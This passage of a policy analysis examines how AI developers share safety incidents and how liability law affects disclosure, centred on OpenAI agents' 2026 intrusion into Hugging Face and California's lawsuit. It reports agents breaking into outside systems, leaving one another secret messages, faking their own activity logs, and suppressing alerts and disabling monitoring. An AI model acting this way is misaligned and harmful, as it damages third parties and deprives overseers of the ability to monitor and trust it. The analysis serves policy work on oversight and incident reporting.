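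A developer also loses very little by refusing, so it can hold out longer than the vaccine makers, who had 100 million unsold doses. A legislature can change this by making disclosure a condition of selling the model. A developer that still refused would give up its market, as a reactor builder would have in 1957. Illinois has required audits of the largest developers without offering them immunity.

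AI developers already sell powerful models without a limit on their liability. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, and it has stayed in business. If developers said that they could no longer sell such models without a limit, the parallel with Price-Anderson would be closer. That threat would become more credible if insurers cancelled developers' existing cover, as they did with the vaccine makers.

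The older schemes also obtained safety information through licensing and testing rather than through indemnities. Reactor owners had to submit a report on the hazards before getting a licence. In 1976 the Food and Drug Administration tested every batch of swine flu vaccine, found almost 30% of the vaccine too weak and held it back until it met the standard. A law that indemnified AI developers without requiring a similar inspection would copy the expensive part of these schemes without their safety checks.

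If Congress wanted to protect AI developers against catastrophic claims, the nuclear industry's shared contribution would be a better model than immunity. Under such a scheme, the plumbing wholesaler in the invented incident could collect its $2 million without proving carelessness. Each developer would also have a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety, much as Gordon and colleagues proposed for companies sharing security information. But the nuclear pool draws on 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Six developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion to match the $15 billion that reactor owners have pledged.

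## What have AI developers shared under voluntary agreements and legal duties?

The largest AI developers have shared a good deal, although they could refuse and still sell their models. Six have agreed to exchange safety information with one another, at least three have let a government institute test models before release, and four confirmed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. They had little legal protection for this sharing beyond what they could write into their own contracts. They have also withheld a lot. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 of them public.

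### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers peculiar to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can tell one another about:

- weaknesses in a model, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past its refusals);
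- threats to a model, such as a group trying to steal it;
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the members' experts and counsel spent a year settling the agreement's scope and establishing "necessary legal protections". During that year the Forum also tried out briefings on findings that members had already published, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse. The agreement presumably lets members exchange information they would not publish.

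This is the closest thing in AI to a case of companies sharing more after getting legal protection, though only a loose match. No member is known to have refused to share information beforehand. The Forum was also set up in 2023 partly to share safety information, so its members would probably have signed a sharing agreement eventually.

Recipients can use what they learn only for listed purposes, all related to safety or security. Suppose the developer in the invented incident tells the other five that its agent used a stray password. They could use the report to test for the same behaviour, train their own models to avoid it, or monitor for it. The list would not cover using the report to make their agents better at finding passwords or to win over the developer's customers.

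These limits bind only the companies that signed. The plumbing wholesaler did not sign, so it or a state attorney general could subpoena the report from any of the six. The lawyers' protections can help with trade secrets and antitrust compliance, but a contract between rival companies can't prevent evidence from being shown to a jury.

Nobody outside the Forum can tell how much its members share. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is used. In May 2026 the Forum called its first year's results "promising" and credited the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member firms, but gave no examples or counts. Auditors of the government's cyber exchange could count the members that contributed. No such count is available for the Forum, so Gordon and colleagues' prediction that rivals will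 free ride remains untested for AI.

One case suggests that the exchange may have missed something important. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity by its agents in May 2026. Anthropic reviewed its own test runs for intrusions only after OpenAI went public in July, and it found three. Either OpenAI did not pass on a useful warning in May, or Anthropic received one and did not review its runs in response. The public disclosure seems to have prompted a review that a private warning could have prompted two months earlier.

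### Government testers, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the US institute now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI has also tested both companies' models, and Google said in November 2025 that it had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3. The terms vary by test, including how much time testers get and whether the developer's safeguards stay on.

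Developers benefit from giving this access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which the company fixed within one business day. This benefit (B in the earlier formula) outweighed the risk without any immunity.

A developer that gives a government institute access to its models has to accept that the institute may publish unflattering findings. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" towards real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

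In September 2026, two developers made promises that went further. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. Neither company is known to have made its promise conditional on legal protection. The value of the promises depends on whether the evaluators can read incident logs, choose their own questions and publish without permission. OpenAI's terms for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, described below, give some reason for caution.

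On 29 September, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports California's criticism that Washington is leaving AI companies "to police themselves". The accord is weak evidence about legal protection either way, since companies risked little by signing it.

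Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies would be less wary of sharing with a body they run themselves, but everyone else would trust it somewhat less.

### A confidential channel with no safe harbour

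The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies that NVIDIA helped to found in July 2026, has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is closer to aviation's reporting system. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published a request for comments on SAFE on 4 August. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped to write the draft, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). The alliance had more than 120 members by then, including Amazon and Microsoft.

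Under the draft, companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI agents. The alliance would notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur at different companies, and publish guidance based on them. It might also publish tests and detection rules that others could run. This would help address the complaint by members of the cyber exchange about indicators without context.

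Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails "never gets published". Sharing these reports also adds the most to a developer's legal risk, since no victim knows about the near misses.

SAFE offers little in return for that risk. TinyFish, a technology company, compared the draft with the aviation system and found no safe harbour for companies that disclose. Reports would go to the alliance, whereas pilots' reports go to NASA. The draft lists removing identifying details as a principle, but the alliance had not yet put it into practice. The drafters promise independent governance that no single vendor controls.

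A private alliance could close some of these gaps by appointing an outside recipient and deleting names, but only a legislature or the regulator concerned can promise that regulators will waive a penalty or that courts will refuse a subpoena. SAFE was still a draft in August, so its membership shows interest in the idea but does not show whether members are willing to report.

### How the Hugging Face attack became public

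The record of the Hugging Face attack shows what a developer disclosed under heavy public pressure, and when. The dates below come from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site; Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026); and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
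| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent broke in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that state law did not require a report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation |
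| 4 September | Reuters links OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May |
| October | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion. It had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face's announcement. That is quick, but the FBI was already involved, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping its role secret.

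Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, got access to investigate, but OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They also did not assess whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

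A claimant alleging negligence would ask these questions. The agents' actions are embarrassing, but what OpenAI knew in May and how it responded could decide a case. The restrictions therefore look like the work of cautious lawyers. OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment, and it may have had other reasons, such as finishing the investigation quickly or keeping security details from attackers. Still, this comes closer than anything else in the public record to showing that legal risk shaped what a developer let outsiders see.

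Incidents that the victims had not publicised took longer to emerge. Reuters reported the hijacking of the German website nearly four months after it happened. California alleges that OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Notice about Australia's Medicare portal, which serves the public health insurance scheme, came months later. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the affected organisations.

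Anthropic's record complicates the picture. It published its three intrusions within three days of telling the victims, and nobody had forced its hand.

### Did the law require OpenAI to report the attack?

Probably not in California, New York or Illinois. Arnold and Llerena point out that the three states define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of its four categories require actual harm on a scale the attack did not reach. The fourth has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

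1. The model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether there had been deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. They thought the second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and did not plan to attack a real company. The third condition seemed hardest to meet.

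METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. California's Office of Emergency Services had told legislators on 10 August, before METR published this finding, that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Whether the risk of catastrophe increased is still debatable, so the office may have been right, but it reached its view without the best evidence. The law is awkward here because a developer may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knows whether it has to report it, and whatever it finds is discoverable.

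Even a compulsory report might have lacked detail. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. They list what such a report would leave out, including how secure the test environment was, how quickly OpenAI noticed the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI's voluntary account in August gave far more detail than the law would have required, but OpenAI chose which details to include.

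*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, states that OpenAI notified EU authorities but does not indicate whether the company thought it had to. The brief adds that the EU regime requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, so the rest of the industry may have learned nothing from a confidential notice.

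### What California did with OpenAI's disclosures

California is using OpenAI's safety publications against the company in a lawsuit. In October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Attorney General Rob Bonta cites both publications in his complaint, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

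Hugging Face had already made the July attack public, but these findings might never have come out if OpenAI had not disclosed them. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI also told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

In the complaint, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, contrasting the 80 incidents with the 27 that OpenAI had reported publicly. A lawyer for another developer could see this as a reason to disclose either more or less. Publishing all 80 would have removed the contrast but given the state at least 53 more incidents to cite.

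The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. But the complaint also includes claims about misleading the public, and a court could count those violations differently. An order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models or to give up profits would matter much more to the company.

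OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The case only partly fits their warning, because Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed intrusions and California did not name them as defendants. OpenAI had the largest known attack and, by its own count, many other incidents, which may explain the difference better than its openness does.

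A use restriction like Moran's would not have prevented most of this, because Bonta could still have quoted OpenAI's publications and demanded its logs. A developer with such protection might move its most candid work from public reports to confidential ones, which would give the government more information but leave everyone else with less.

### Reports filed under the new laws

California has not yet published an official count of incident reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel through which developers can report incidents and submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the public has almost no information about what developers have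 reported, because California exempts the individual reports from records requests.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. She also said that when the law passed, none of the leading companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. If the January report shows no incidents, it will be hard to tell whether developers had no qualifying incidents, decided that borderline cases did not count, or ignored the law. OpenAI's 80 incidents suggest that the law's definition of an incident could by itself keep the number of reports close to zero.

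The European Commission is not known to have published a count either. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed its code of practice in 2025, although Google warned that some requirements might expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on serious incidents, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright.

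The AI Act requires Meta to report incidents even though it refused to sign the code, and companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. Meta's refusal is therefore better evidence of its attitude to the regulator than of how many incidents it will report. The signatories' behaviour is a little more informative, because they accepted specific reporting deadlines without receiving immunity or limits on how their reports could be used.

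| Developer | Voluntary sharing | Known incident disclosures in 2026 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forum; CAISI and UK AISI | Hugging Face and others; 27 public by November, California alleges | Signed |
| Anthropic | Forum; CAISI and UK AISI | Three organisations entered in tests | Signed |
| Google | Forum; UK AISI | Three companies entered in a test | Signed |
| Meta | Forum | One outside service entered in a test | Refused |
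| Microsoft and Amazon | Forum; SAFE alliance | None described here | Signed |
| xAI | "May" share with outsiders, in its own framework | None described here | Safety chapter only |

The companies with no disclosures may have had fewer incidents, run fewer dangerous tests or looked less hard. The table doesn't show which, so OpenAI's long list doesn't prove that the company is the least safe or the most honest.

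### Why developers say they hold back

Developers rarely explain why they refused to share something in a particular case. Most of their statements, often made through the Forum, are about proposed rules or sharing in general, and companies have an interest in how legislators receive these statements.

| Reason | What developers or the Forum have said |
|---|---|
| Liability | The Forum warns that fear of lawsuits and penalties quickly erodes the value of sharing. Meta cited legal uncertainty when it refused the EU code. |
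| Secrecy | The Forum designed its agreement to protect intellectual property. Google raised trade secrets when it signed the EU code. |
| Security | The Forum calls for trusted, secure channels, but no developer quoted here gives this as its reason for withholding an incident. |
| Cost | The Forum argues that short deadlines can put unrealistic burdens on companies that have not finished investigating. |
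| Reputation | No developer quoted here gives this reason. Families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege it, and OpenAI denies it. |
| Distrust of the recipient | The Forum describes sharing as heavily dependent on trust and keeps it among member firms for now. |

The Forum lists liability alongside competitive disadvantage but doesn't indicate which matters more. The best-known statement that liability makes developers reluctant comes from researchers, Kolt and colleagues. McGregor, who describes corporate silence, was asking companies for records. Both accounts may well be right, but neither comes from a developer explaining its own decision.

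The absence of a reason from companies' statements is hard to interpret. A company gains nothing by announcing that it hid an accident to protect its image, so reputation may matter far more than the statements suggest. Liability is a more respectable reason to give, and companies can ask legislatures to protect them from it.

### Has any developer said that protection would change its decision?

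No developer is known to have named records that it would hand over in return for a safe harbour or an indemnity. The Forum asks in its brief for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing, but it doesn't identify anything that members would then release. Amodei has come closest, by arguing that competitors need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, but much of that coordination is slowing development down together rather than disclosing incidents.

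OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 3444 shows that it wanted immunity from liability for catastrophes. The bill required very little beyond what OpenAI already published, so the company's support does not show that it would have shared more in exchange for immunity.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked for an amendment to SB 53 that would make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had earlier opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The passages quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* contain no request for a safe harbour.

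This was also lobbying. OpenAI had just had a very public failure, and a rule that applied to its rivals would make them look for similar failures of their own. But it is evidence against the idea that developers will accept wider obligations only if legislators protect them first.

There is also no clear case of a developer joining a scheme because it had received statutory protection. No legislature has yet offered AI developers a strong use restriction, so they have had little statutory protection to accept. The Forum's members signed after their lawyers had arranged contractual protections, and the signatories of the EU code received confidentiality and some help in showing that they comply. Both groups had several other reasons to take part.

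### Should near misses be compulsory?

The Forum wants voluntary channels for near misses and less serious incidents, and compulsory reports only for events that meet precise thresholds. It argues that a broad duty would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. GovAI instead recommends compulsory reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena also want reports before harm occurs, because reports required only after mass deaths would mostly contain what the government already knows.

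The Forum warns that developers will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. This is plausible, but it depends on how the law defines the trigger. SB 53's deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, whether or not it tells anyone, so sharing the incident with the Forum would not create the duty. It would leave a dated record that the developer knew, which makes a missed deadline harder to hide. A company that already intended to comply loses little from this. The Forum's argument is stronger for ambiguous cases, where a developer might avoid discussing an odd result with rivals in case a regulator later calls it an incident. The Forum publishes no counts, so nobody can check whether its members shared less after SB 53 took effect.

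The events of 2026 favour a broader reporting duty. Companies voluntarily disclosed important facts, but they chose which ones, and by California's account OpenAI had published about a third of its incidents. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by developers, victims and government testers. Relying on these sources is a poor substitute for requiring developers to report incidents.

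A reporting duty still depends on developers being candid, and legal protection could encourage that. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports alongside the wider duty. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a short notice first and a full report after they have contained the incident, combine routine reports into periodic ones, and in some cases anonymise them. These changes would lower K as well as legal risk. Kolt and colleagues suggest a financial incentive, in which a developer pays a sum up front and gets it back in stages as long as it takes part in good faith. The deposit would encourage members to act in good faith, but a developer already reluctant to share would be even more reluctant if it had to pay first.

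In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The recommendations Newsom published on 18 November would expand reporting, require independent testing and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

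The published summary of those recommendations mentions no safe harbour. The proposed reporting duty would probably produce more incident reports than California receives now, but they would go to a state that could switch off a developer's model and that had sued OpenAI two days before the recommendations, partly on the basis of what OpenAI had disclosed. Without some limit on how the attorney general can use the reports, developers' lawyers will edit them heavily.
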